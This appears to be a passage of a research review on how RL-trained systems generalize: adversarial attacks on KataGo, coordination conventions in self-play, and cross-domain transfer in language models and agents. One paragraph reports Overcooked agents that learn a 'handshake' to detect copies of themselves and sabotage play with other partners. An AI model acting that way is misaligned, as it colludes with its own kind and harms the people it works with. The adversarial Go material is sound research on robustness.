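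*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Go players place stones on a grid to surround territory, and capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, the number of positions the program examines before each move.

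The attackers trained a second program, the adversary, by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attackers could query that network but could not see its weights. They started training against weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary began to win.

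The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, KataGo got no credit for territory that still contained enemy stones. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack completely. The attackers then trained a new adversary against the protected program, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

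This second adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often lowered this estimate only one move before losing the ring.

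The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it must beat KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by playing better Go. In Witty and colleagues' terms, the ring positions are off-policy. They are legal and can be reached by ordinary moves, but playing against copies of itself had not taught KataGo to handle them.

Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A program that loses to amateurs, as the adversary does, would normally have no chance against either. A Go expert among the researchers learned the method by studying the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. Other players have since used the method on ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

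KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, and it lost all 50 games against one later version of KataGo that used a little search. After further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against that version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continued training on hand-built positions. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo trained against each new adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The third replaced the convolutional network, which processes an image through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

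| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
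| Nine rounds | Ring, same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The other attacks are all variants of the ring that differ in its shape or in the stones inside it. These differences are subtle to a human player and make the ring no harder to defend.

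The defences made attacks require more computation, and the new adversary rarely beat the nine-round program when that program searched more deeply. But no defence held against every freshly trained adversary. Since the transformer also failed, Tseng and colleagues rule out convolutional networks as the cause and suspect self-play. An agent that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same misjudgements, so it is unlikely to explore the positions that would expose them.

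### Partners and private conventions

When the other player is a partner, a shared misjudgement may not lower the training score, and a shared habit can raise it. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without talking to each other. They score only if they choose the same lever, earning 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other. Zero-shot coordination means working with an unfamiliar partner without practising together.

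In self-play, the agent settles on one of the nine full-value levers and always scores the maximum of 1 with its copy. A second agent, trained separately, also settles on one of the nine, but not necessarily the same one. When the two are paired, they have a 1 in 9 chance of matching and otherwise score nothing, so their expected score is 0.11.

The nine levers are interchangeable, in the sense that swapping their labels leaves the game unchanged. Hu and colleagues call such a relabelling a symmetry. Self-play rewards two copies for treating interchangeable options differently in the same arbitrary way, like drivers who all keep to the left. Their alternative, other-play, looks for the policy that maximises

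E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where J is the team's expected return, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and φ is a symmetry drawn at random. During training, each agent sees the game under its own random relabelling. A habit such as "pull the third lever" no longer produces a match, because the third lever for one agent is usually another lever for its partner. Only the 0.9 lever can be recognised under every relabelling. Agents trained by other-play choose it and earn 0.9 with their copies and with each other.

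Hanabi is a richer test, in which players cooperate to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, for a maximum score of 25. They can see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes a private code that self-play can produce, in which the hint "blue" means "play the first card from the left". A partner from another training run may interpret the hint differently. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) reports 30 self-play runs on a tiny version of the game, each from a different random starting point. Agents from different runs learned different conventions and miscoordinated when paired.

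Hu and colleagues report that, in the full game, agents trained with other-play scored higher than self-play agents when paired with separately trained partners and, in preliminary tests, with people. But other-play removes only conventions that depend on symmetries. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes agents trained with other-play that tend to signal "play this card" by naming its rank. Other-play's shuffling of the colours does not prevent this convention, and a partner used to colour hints may not understand it.

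*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports scores for three-player Hanabi with matched and unmatched partners. Its method trains agents that use no conventions at the first level. Clone Bot is a program that imitates human players.

| Method | With copies of itself | With agents from other training runs | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |

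The other-play agents score more than three points higher than the off-belief agents when paired with their own copies, and three points lower when paired with strangers. The off-belief agents give up conventions, so their scores fall very little when their partners change. However, the strangers in the middle column are still agents trained by the same algorithm. Agents from both methods score much lower with Clone Bot, although some of the drop may reflect Clone Bot's own mistakes, since the whole team shares one score.

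Hu and colleagues prove that other-play is a designer's best choice when the partner's designer also uses it. Human partners have not agreed to any such method and have their own habits, which an agent has to learn from somewhere. Carroll and colleagues (2019) worked on this problem in Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen. Hu and colleagues cite that work for the observation that self-play in complex environments produces strategies unlike human ones. Carroll and colleagues built a model of human players from recorded behaviour and trained an agent to respond well to it. Unlike other-play, this method requires data about the people the agent will meet.

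Developers can also train an agent with a varied set of artificial partners, but such sets are hard to produce. One obvious method rewards new agents for scoring well with their copies and badly with existing agents, to encourage different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes how agents trained this way in Overcooked can instead learn a "handshake", a way to tell from a partner's moves whether it is a copy, and then sabotage the game if it isn't. Two such agents may cook in much the same way and still score badly together. When training rewards low scores with other agents, those scores are therefore weak evidence that the agents' conventions differ.

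### How quickly people and programs recover

People can also do worse when a game changes. Blüml and colleagues tested people on the 15 Atari games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. Scores fell noticeably in Ms. Pac-Man when the maze changed. The players may have been tired, or they may have learned a safe route through one particular maze, which would be the same fault as the Amidar agent's. The useful comparison is how quickly people and agents recover after a change.

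The participants recovered quickly, and their scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. The agents, which had trained on 200 million frames, or more than a month of continuous play, mostly did worse. However, the people had a lifetime's knowledge of things like roads and cars. They also had 15 minutes to adjust to the altered game, while the agents could not learn during the test. This makes the results a less fair comparison of human learning with reinforcement learning, though still a fair one for someone who plans to deploy a fixed program.

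In the nine-round Go experiment, KataGo could train against each new adversary, and it quickly learned to beat each one in over 95% of games when it had enough search. But learning to defend against one ring did not prepare it for the next. In May 2024, after almost a year and a half of training on such positions, it still lost most of its games to attacks that used a ring of a new shape. Tseng and colleagues note that a person can easily explain the defence to a novice, and that people find the later variants no harder to handle. A human player needs only one explanation to handle all the variants, but KataGo seems to need separate practice for each.

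The comparison still favours people in one respect, because the ring adversary trained against an unchanging version of KataGo for the equivalent of more than 2,000 days on a single graphics processor. Nobody can practise for that long against a human professional whose play stays the same, so the worst human blind spots in Go may remain undiscovered.

Whether an agent can recover from a failure to coordinate with a partner depends on whether it can use what happened in the previous round. Two people choosing among ten equally good levers can pick at random until they match and then stay with that lever, which takes ten rounds on average. Two agents with fixed policies that always pull different levers will never match. Hu and colleagues' setting allows only one meeting, so this kind of recovery is impossible. In research on ad hoc teamwork, an agent can learn about its partners as they play,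 and large collections of generated games such as XLand give agents practice in adapting to unfamiliar rules and players.

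## Language models trained on one subject and tested on others

KataGo learned Go from a blank network, so its training had no other skill to improve or damage. A language model starts reinforcement learning with skills in many subjects, so training it on mathematics alone can raise or lower its scores in law or programming. Developers would benefit from gains in other subjects because a program can instantly check the answer to a mathematics problem, but few graders can judge legal advice. For the same reason, most open research of this kind trains models on mathematics and code.

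### An index of transfer from mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available models that various developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics did not carry the gain over to other subjects, and those trained by reinforcement learning did better elsewhere than those trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). To compare them, the researchers defined a transferability index:

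TI = 100 × ΔR(other tasks) / ΔR(mathematics)

Here ΔR is the average, over the benchmarks in a group, of (score after training − score before) / score before. An index of 50 means the other tasks improved half as much as mathematics, in proportion to their starting scores. A negative index means the model got better at mathematics and worse at the rest.

The surveyed models differed in size, data and much else, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One copy trained on mathematics problems by GRPO, with a reward for a correct final answer. Another copy learned by SFT to imitate a larger Qwen model's worked solutions to the same problems. Some of the scores, in percent:

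| Benchmark | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

On tasks that need little reasoning, such as the last two, the index was +29.3 for the first copy and −41.2 for the second.

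The index divides by the starting score, so a benchmark on which the base model scores very low can outweigh all the others. ACPBench accounts for 87% of the first copy's summed gain on the four other reasoning benchmarks, and CoQA accounts for 88% of its gain on the four that need little reasoning. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) later tested the same base model on ACPBench and measured 54.3%, whereas the first team had measured 10.7%. Much of the apparent gain in planning therefore probably came from how the first team asked for answers or scored them.

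For the other reasoning tasks, the paper reports an index of 79.6 after reinforcement learning and 68.6 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but recalculating the index from the paper's own scores gives about 84 and 86. Excluding ACPBench changes these to about 15 and zero. The index also becomes very large when mathematics barely improves. A third copy of the model, trained to imitate solutions without extended reasoning, has an index of 741.5, although its average mathematics score rose only from 27.7% to 32.3%.

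### Which subjects gain

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to six subjects in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. Their collection, GURU, contains 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting a program's inputs or outputs without running it) and questions about data tables. They trained separate copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, each on 3,000 problems from a single subject, and tested every copy on all six.

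Mathematics, code and science scores rose after training on other subjects, while logic, simulation and table scores rose mainly after training on the subject itself. The researchers hypothesize that the base models' earlier training included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so practice in almost any subject brings out those skills, but the models still have to learn the skills that were rarer in that training. Some models' mathematics scores can rise even when the rewards are random, which fits this explanation.

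However, familiarity is hard to separate from difficulty. In mathematics and code, training on other subjects raised scores much more on easier benchmarks, such as MATH500 and HumanEval, than on harder ones, such as AIME and LiveCodeBench. Scores barely rose on the tasks where they started lowest, such as the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI. From each run, the researchers kept the version with the best average score across all the subjects. This favours versions that transfer well, so a developer who stops training when the mathematics score peaks may see less transfer.

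The difficulty of the training problems also affects transfer. In one comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mostly hard mathematics problems scored 21.7% on AIME 2024, against 15.8% for a model trained on the full range of difficulty. But it scored 73.1% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, against 82.3% for the other model.

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive" subjects such as medicine, law and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others. But eight of the models got worse even in their own training subjects, and without two coding models from the same family, the average change in the training subjects is −0.2 points. The survey is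 therefore weak evidence about how successful training in one subject affects performance in others.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues also did their own training runs, which are easier to interpret. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-intensive subjects. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics but lost 1.8 points on everything else combined, because a loss on the knowledge-intensive tasks outweighed a gain in code. The knowledge copy improved at mathematics but got worse at the knowledge-intensive tasks it was trained on. The researchers suggest that knowledge-intensive subjects share no common method, so practice in one need not help in another.

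A different training algorithm gave a similar result for mathematics. But when the researchers started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, mathematics training raised scores by 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points outside it. They count this as further evidence of weak transfer because the gain outside mathematics was smaller, although it was statistically significant by their own test.

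### Reasoning or answer format

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Can One Domain Help Others?* that mathematics training helps with puzzles but hurts coding. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 10,000 mathematics problems. Its average puzzle score rose from 9.1% to 24.1%, and its average coding score fell from 67.5% to 60.6%. Each average combines only two benchmarks, and the scores on the individual benchmarks make the conclusion less secure.

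The whole fall in coding comes from MBPP, where the score dropped from 64.8% to 39.2%. On HumanEval, which also asks for short Python functions, the score rose from 70.1% to 82.0%. The researchers included three worked examples before each MBPP question and none before the HumanEval questions, so the trained model may have become worse at handling prompts that include examples while its programming improved.

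Most of the puzzle gain comes from zebra puzzles, in which the solver combines clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. Mathematics training raised the base model's score on these from 0.3% to 21.5%. Training on Python code instead raised it to 31.2%, close to the 31.5% that the instruction-tuned version of the same model scores without any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore probably taught the base model to lay out its answers so that the grader could read them. Knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out who is lying, provide better evidence of transfer. Mathematics training raised the base model's score on these from 17.9% to 26.7%, and the instruction-tuned model's from 10.1% to 25.0%.

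Narrower training did more damage. Training only on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, raised the base model's Countdown score from 1% to 77% but cut its average coding score to 30%. Skill in mathematics didn't transfer even to this arithmetic game. Training on general mathematics problems left the Countdown score at about zero, apparently because the model kept failing to use every number exactly once.

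### From puzzles to olympiad mathematics

Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles also raised the base model's score on MATH500 from 56.4% to 68.4%, compared with 76.0% after mathematics training. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of transfer on much harder problems. They started with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model whose earlier training had included mathematics but not reinforcement learning, then trained it only on four kinds of grid puzzle.

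The researchers first trained the model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct puzzle solutions generated by a DeepSeek model. They then trained it with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that they found more stable for very long answers. Some runs added a novelty bonus, an extra reward for correct solutions that the SFT model was unlikely to produce. The main test was Pass@32 on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 difficult competition problems.

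| Version of the model | Pass@32 |
|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 16% |
| After SFT on puzzles | 23% |
| After SFT and ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles | 29% |
| After SFT and reinforcement learning with the novelty bonus | 36% |

Each row differs from the one before by only six or seven problems, so any single step could be due to chance. The total rise of 20 points is less likely to be. The last stage helped less on 123 other competition problems, where the version with the bonus solved 49.6%, compared with 46.3% after SFT.

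Since the puzzles taught no mathematics, Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the gains to better searching and checking with knowledge the model already had. They trained a classifier to label each stretch of the model's reasoning. In solutions to the olympiad problems, ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average length of the longest unbroken run of calculating, checking and setting up. But the model also made 70% fewer tentative guesses and abandoned an approach 80% less often. The novelty bonus kept both closer to their earlier levels. This suggests that ordinary training had made the model better at carrying out an approach but less likely to try another.

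### Whether training adds abilities or selects among them

The choice of Pass@32 reflects a dispute about what reinforcement learning does to a language model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but fewer when each had many attempts. They concluded that training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, but does not enable it to find new ones.

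Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that much longer training does extend the range of problems a model can solve. They reported solutions that the base model failed to find even after many attempts, particularly in areas where it was weak. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found both patterns in models trained on all of GURU. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, but the 32-billion-parameter one never did. On zebra puzzles, training raised Pass@N at both sizes.

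The measurement is open to dispute. A trained model's answers vary less, and Cheng, Hao and colleagues recovered some of the lost Pass@N by sampling with more randomness. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed that the comparison can change if one counts only answers reached by correct reasoning, not lucky guesses.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues give the most detailed counts. They sampled 1,024 answers to each question from Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, before and after training the models on mathematics alone.

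| Benchmark and model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Qwen | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025, Gemma | 18.1% | 20.5% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| BoxNet, Qwen | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| BoxNet, Gemma | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

The AIME rows are poor evidence for either side. Each year's test has 30 questions, so every change in Pass@1024 amounts to two questions. For Qwen, four questions account for the changes across both years, and three of them depend on between one and three correct answers out of 1,024. Repeating the sampling could easily reverse the result.

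BoxNet gives clearer results. Each of its 100 tasks requires a plan that moves coloured boxes to their targets, sometimes with a required stop on the way. After training, Gemma solved 14 more tasks at least once, but its average success rate fell because it became less reliable on the 16 it could already solve. On one of the newly solved tasks, it produced no correct plans in 1,024 attempts before training and 749 afterwards. A model with a true success rate of up to about 0.3% could plausibly fail all 1,024 attempts, so this is either a new ability or a large amplification of a very rare one.

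Losses can be just as large. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen on mathematics and code together. One programming problem asks for the sum of all pairwise differences in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the list first. The trained version never solved it because every program it wrote was too slow. But the same training raised Pass@1 on programming problems as a whole from 19.7% to 31.6%.

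### The same problems, opposite effects

The two base models trained on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, but their scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. Some of the changes were tiny. The table gives selected scores in percent, with SFT on the same 40,000 worked solutions for comparison.

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after RL | Qwen after SFT | Gemma before | Gemma after RL | Gemma after SFT |
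|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| ToolUse (calling a program) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |

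Gemma had already been tuned to follow instructions, while Qwen had not, and Gemma also gained much less in mathematics, so the contrast between them cannot be attributed to model family alone. The results still show that knowing which problems a model was trained on is not enough to predict where it will improve.

The new results also weaken the earlier finding by Huan and colleagues. The new experiment reused their problems and Qwen base model, but reinforcement learning made the model worse at following instructions and detecting false statements, whereas in their run it had slightly improved the first and improved the second.

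An example from ToolUse shows how a model's score can fall even though it retains the relevant knowledge. One task asked for five facts about axolotls through a particular tool. The base model made one correct call and stopped. After mathematics training, Qwen made the same correct call, but then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the call several times. The grader marked the answer wrong.

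Performance outside the training subject was also harder to forecast. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted curves to Qwen's scores over the first 200 training steps and used the curves to predict scores up to step 350. The predictions were accurate for mathematics but less reliable for programming and planning.

### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

To explain how the same kind of training can both widen and narrow what a model solves, Cheng, Huang and colleagues divide an answer to a problem x into a strategy z, such as exhaustive search or algebraic simplification, and the text y that carries it out:

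π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

The researchers used another language model to sort 16 answers to each of 240 questions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies are not necessarily new to the model, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 answers in 44% of cases.

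Their theorem describes how training on some problems changes the choice of strategy on a new problem x′. Each training problem xᵢ has an overlap with x′, which measures how similar the model's internal descriptions of the two problems are. A strategy's support is the sum of the overlaps over all the training problems that it can solve:

support(z) = Σ c(x′, xᵢ), summed over the training problems that z solves

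Let S be the set of strategies that tie for the highest support. If training runs to completion and the penalty for departing from the base model is vanishingly small, the trained model uses only the strategies in S and keeps their original proportions. With π₀ as the base model, this means

π(z | x′) = π₀(z | x′) / π₀(S | x′) for z in S, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the base model chooses among three strategies with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two solve every training problem and the third solves none, so training eliminates the third and divides the other two probabilities by their total, 0.8. The new probabilities are 0.625, 0.375 and 0. If the model always carries out its strategy correctly, its success rate on a problem that only the second strategy solves rises from 0.30 to 0.375. On a problem that only the third solves, its success rate falls from 0.20 to zero, so it will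 fail however many times it tries.

This is enough to reproduce the pattern Yue and colleagues found. For example, on a test with eight problems that only the first strategy solves and two that only the third solves, training raises Pass@1 from 44% to 50% and cuts Pass@16 from 99% to 80%.

The opposite result is also possible. Suppose a problem needs a strategy that has a probability of 0.0001 before training, and training eliminates other strategies that together hold 99% of the probability. The needed strategy's probability rises to 0.01, and the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to almost 100%. A rise like the one on BoxNet could therefore occur without the model learning any new strategy.

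The theorem cannot settle whether it did occur that way, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies, each with some probability at the start, and training cannot add to that list. It does show that higher Pass@N at a large N is not proof of a new ability.

Other assumptions limit how literally one can take the formula. The model's internal descriptions of problems must stay fixed during training, and those of different training problems must not overlap, although the researchers say that linear independence would be enough. The model must also be able to learn the training answers exactly. Deriving success rates from strategies further requires assuming that training doesn't change how well the model carries out each strategy on the new problem.

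The requirement of an exact tie is also strict. If 1,000 training problems all overlap equally with the new one, a strategy that solves 999 of them is completely replaced by one that solves all 1,000. Real training shifts the probabilities gradually and stops well before that point. Nobody has measured the overlaps or listed all the strategies for a real model, so the theorem can be used to explain results after the fact but not yet to predict them.

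### Whether supervised fine-tuning only memorises

The title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, states a widely held view. They found that models trained with reinforcement learning handled new rules and changed images in arithmetic and navigation tasks better than models trained with SFT. The 2025 experiment by Huan and colleagues also suggests that reinforcement learning generalizes better. The 2026 results support a weaker claim, that SFT tends to harm performance outside the training subject more than reinforcement learning does.

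In the experiment by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on mathematics made Gemma worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. It made Qwen worse on ten and better on four, and Qwen's science score of 56.1% was higher than after reinforcement learning. Some of the losses probably have little to do with memory. After SFT, both models scored 0.0% on a test with "Yes" or "No" answers. Guessing would get about half of them right, so the models must have been failing to answer in the required form.

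The worked solutions came from a larger Qwen model, which may be why they suited Qwen better than Gemma. The strategy theorem's counterpart for SFT shows more precisely how the teacher can make SFT transfer better or much worse than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning keeps every strategy that does equally well on the relevant training problems, while SFT keeps only those the teacher demonstrated. Suppose that, in the example with three strategies, the teacher always demonstrates the second. The probability of solving a new problem that only the first strategy solves then falls from 0.5 to zero under SFT but rises to 0.625 under reinforcement learning. For a problem that only the second strategy solves, the probability rises to 1 under SFT but only to 0.375 under reinforcement learning.

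The length of SFT may also matter. Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested their SFT models after one and a half passes through the worked solutions, so their results don't show whether longer training would have reversed the losses or made them worse.

The puzzle experiment is the clearest case of SFT transferring to another subject. SFT raised OLMo's Pass@32 on the olympiad problems by seven points, and ordinary reinforcement learning then added about as much again. Before SFT, OLMo's solutions to those problems contained almost no tentative guesses and few checks. After SFT, Maniparambil and colleagues counted an average of two guesses and four checks per solution, although every example the model had imitated was about a grid puzzle.

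## Language-model agents moved to unfamiliar environments

The models in those experiments read a question and wrote an answer, so the main change between training and testing was the subject. An agent that works over many steps faces more changes at once. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the agent reads long product pages and has two commands, search and click. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulated household, the agent reads short descriptions of rooms and has 13 commands, such as open, heat and slice. An agent that moves from the shop to the household also needs different background knowledge, such as where people usually keep apples.

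Small errors also add up over many steps. If a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, an agent with 99% accuracy per step finishes 82% of its tasks, while one with 95% accuracy finishes 36%. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, but an unfamiliar environment can make this harder. For example, ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid command, so an agent cannot tell whether it misnamed an object or tried something impossible.

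### Training in one environment

Xi and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments at a time, then tested them in all five. Besides WebShop and ALFWorld, they used SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, a text game about crafting items in Minecraft; and BabyAI, a grid world where the agent finds and moves objects. The table gives the changes, in points, for the 7-billion-parameter model.

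| Training environment | Change there | Average change in the other four | Best result elsewhere | Worst result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.7 | BabyAI, +12.2 | ALFWorld, −2.4 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | WebShop, +18.5 | ALFWorld, −9.8 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | BabyAI, +11.0 | SearchQA, +1.0 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | BabyAI, +5.9 | SearchQA, −1.6 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | TextCraft, +5.6 | WebShop, −18.3 |

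On average, training raised the score by 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points elsewhere. The original abstract calls transfer to unseen environments "weaker", while the conference version, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, calls it "unstable". "Unstable" fits better, because the largest gain and the largest loss outside the training environment are both about 18 points.

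The largest gain came from training in SearchQA and testing in WebShop. In one example, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box and got irrelevant products, while the trained agent searched for the key details. Training in WebShop helped much less in SearchQA, raising the score by 2.1 points.

The loss after BabyAI training comes entirely from WebShop, where the score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. In the other three environments, the same agent gained 1.8 points on average. For the smaller model, BabyAI training instead raised the WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4 but cut the ALFWorld score from 13.2 to 4.5. The harm from BabyAI training therefore depends on the model as well as the environment.

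Transfer within an environment was far stronger than transfer between environments. Xi and colleagues divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved them. Training on easy WebShop tasks alone raised that model's score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached by training on the hard tasks. In ALFWorld, training on easy tasks raised the hard-task score from 21.4 to 89.7. Much of what the agents learned was probably how to operate that environment, since its easy and hard tasks share the same commands, page layouts and rules.

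### Whether a list of valid actions does the harm

BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at every turn. Xi and colleagues suggest that the agent comes to depend on this list and struggles to choose valid actions in environments without one. They inferred this from the agents' transcripts and did not test it.

For a course project, two Stanford students trained the 3-billion-parameter model in BabyAI twice, once with a list of valid actions at every turn and once with only fixed examples of the command format. The model's BabyAI score rose from 0.273 to 0.321 after training with the list and to 0.323 after training without it. When the students withheld the list at test time, the scores fell to 0.273 and 0.281 respectively, so the agent trained with the list depended on it only slightly more than the other agent did. Neither agent improved in ALFWorld, even with a list of valid actions.

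This is some evidence against a strong dependence on the list, but it does not explain the loss in WebShop. The students did not test WebShop, and they used the smaller model, whose WebShop score had risen after BabyAI training. In ALFWorld, the untrained model succeeded in about one game out of 80, so a fall would have been almost impossible to detect. The students also did only one training run per condition, and their agents gained 5 points in BabyAI, compared with 25 for the same model in the original experiment. A better test would be to train the 7-billion-parameter model without the list and check whether its WebShop score still falls.

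### Training in several environments

Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in two environments in succession, using all 20 ordered pairs. While training in the second environment, the model lost an average of 2 points in the first. The largest loss was 9 points, in TextCraft after training in SearchQA.

They report that the final score in the second environment generally matched or exceeded the score of a model trained only there, but their detailed results show a lower score in 15 of the 20 pairs, usually by only a few points, and a higher score in five. The worst case was BabyAI, where a model that had already trained in ALFWorld reached 75.6, compared with 88.8 for a model that had not.

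Training in a second environment could also undo transfer from the first. Training in TextCraft raised a model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 38.3, but further training in BabyAI cut it to 23.0. By contrast, a model that had trained in WebShop kept almost all of its WebShop score after training in BabyAI.

The order of training also mattered. A model trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 on TextCraft, while one trained in the reverse order scored 25.0, below the untrained model's 33.6. Xi and colleagues suggest that starting with BabyAI helps because it gives more detailed feedback.

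Training on a random mixture of all five environments gave results similar to training on the five one after another. Either method can produce one model that performs well in all five. These results don't measure transfer, however, because all five environments were used in training. Researchers have used much larger collections of generated environments so that they could hold some out for testing.

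### Losses outside the training environment

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* reports mostly losses in unfamiliar environments. The Meta researchers used WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. Their model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so they could not have measured a decline there. They therefore prepared two starting models. They trained one with 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. They trained the other with supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on the model's own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop.

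The table shows the results for the model prepared with SFT. Each figure outside the second column is a success rate in percent, averaged over the last four saved versions of the model. The researchers ran each experiment three times.

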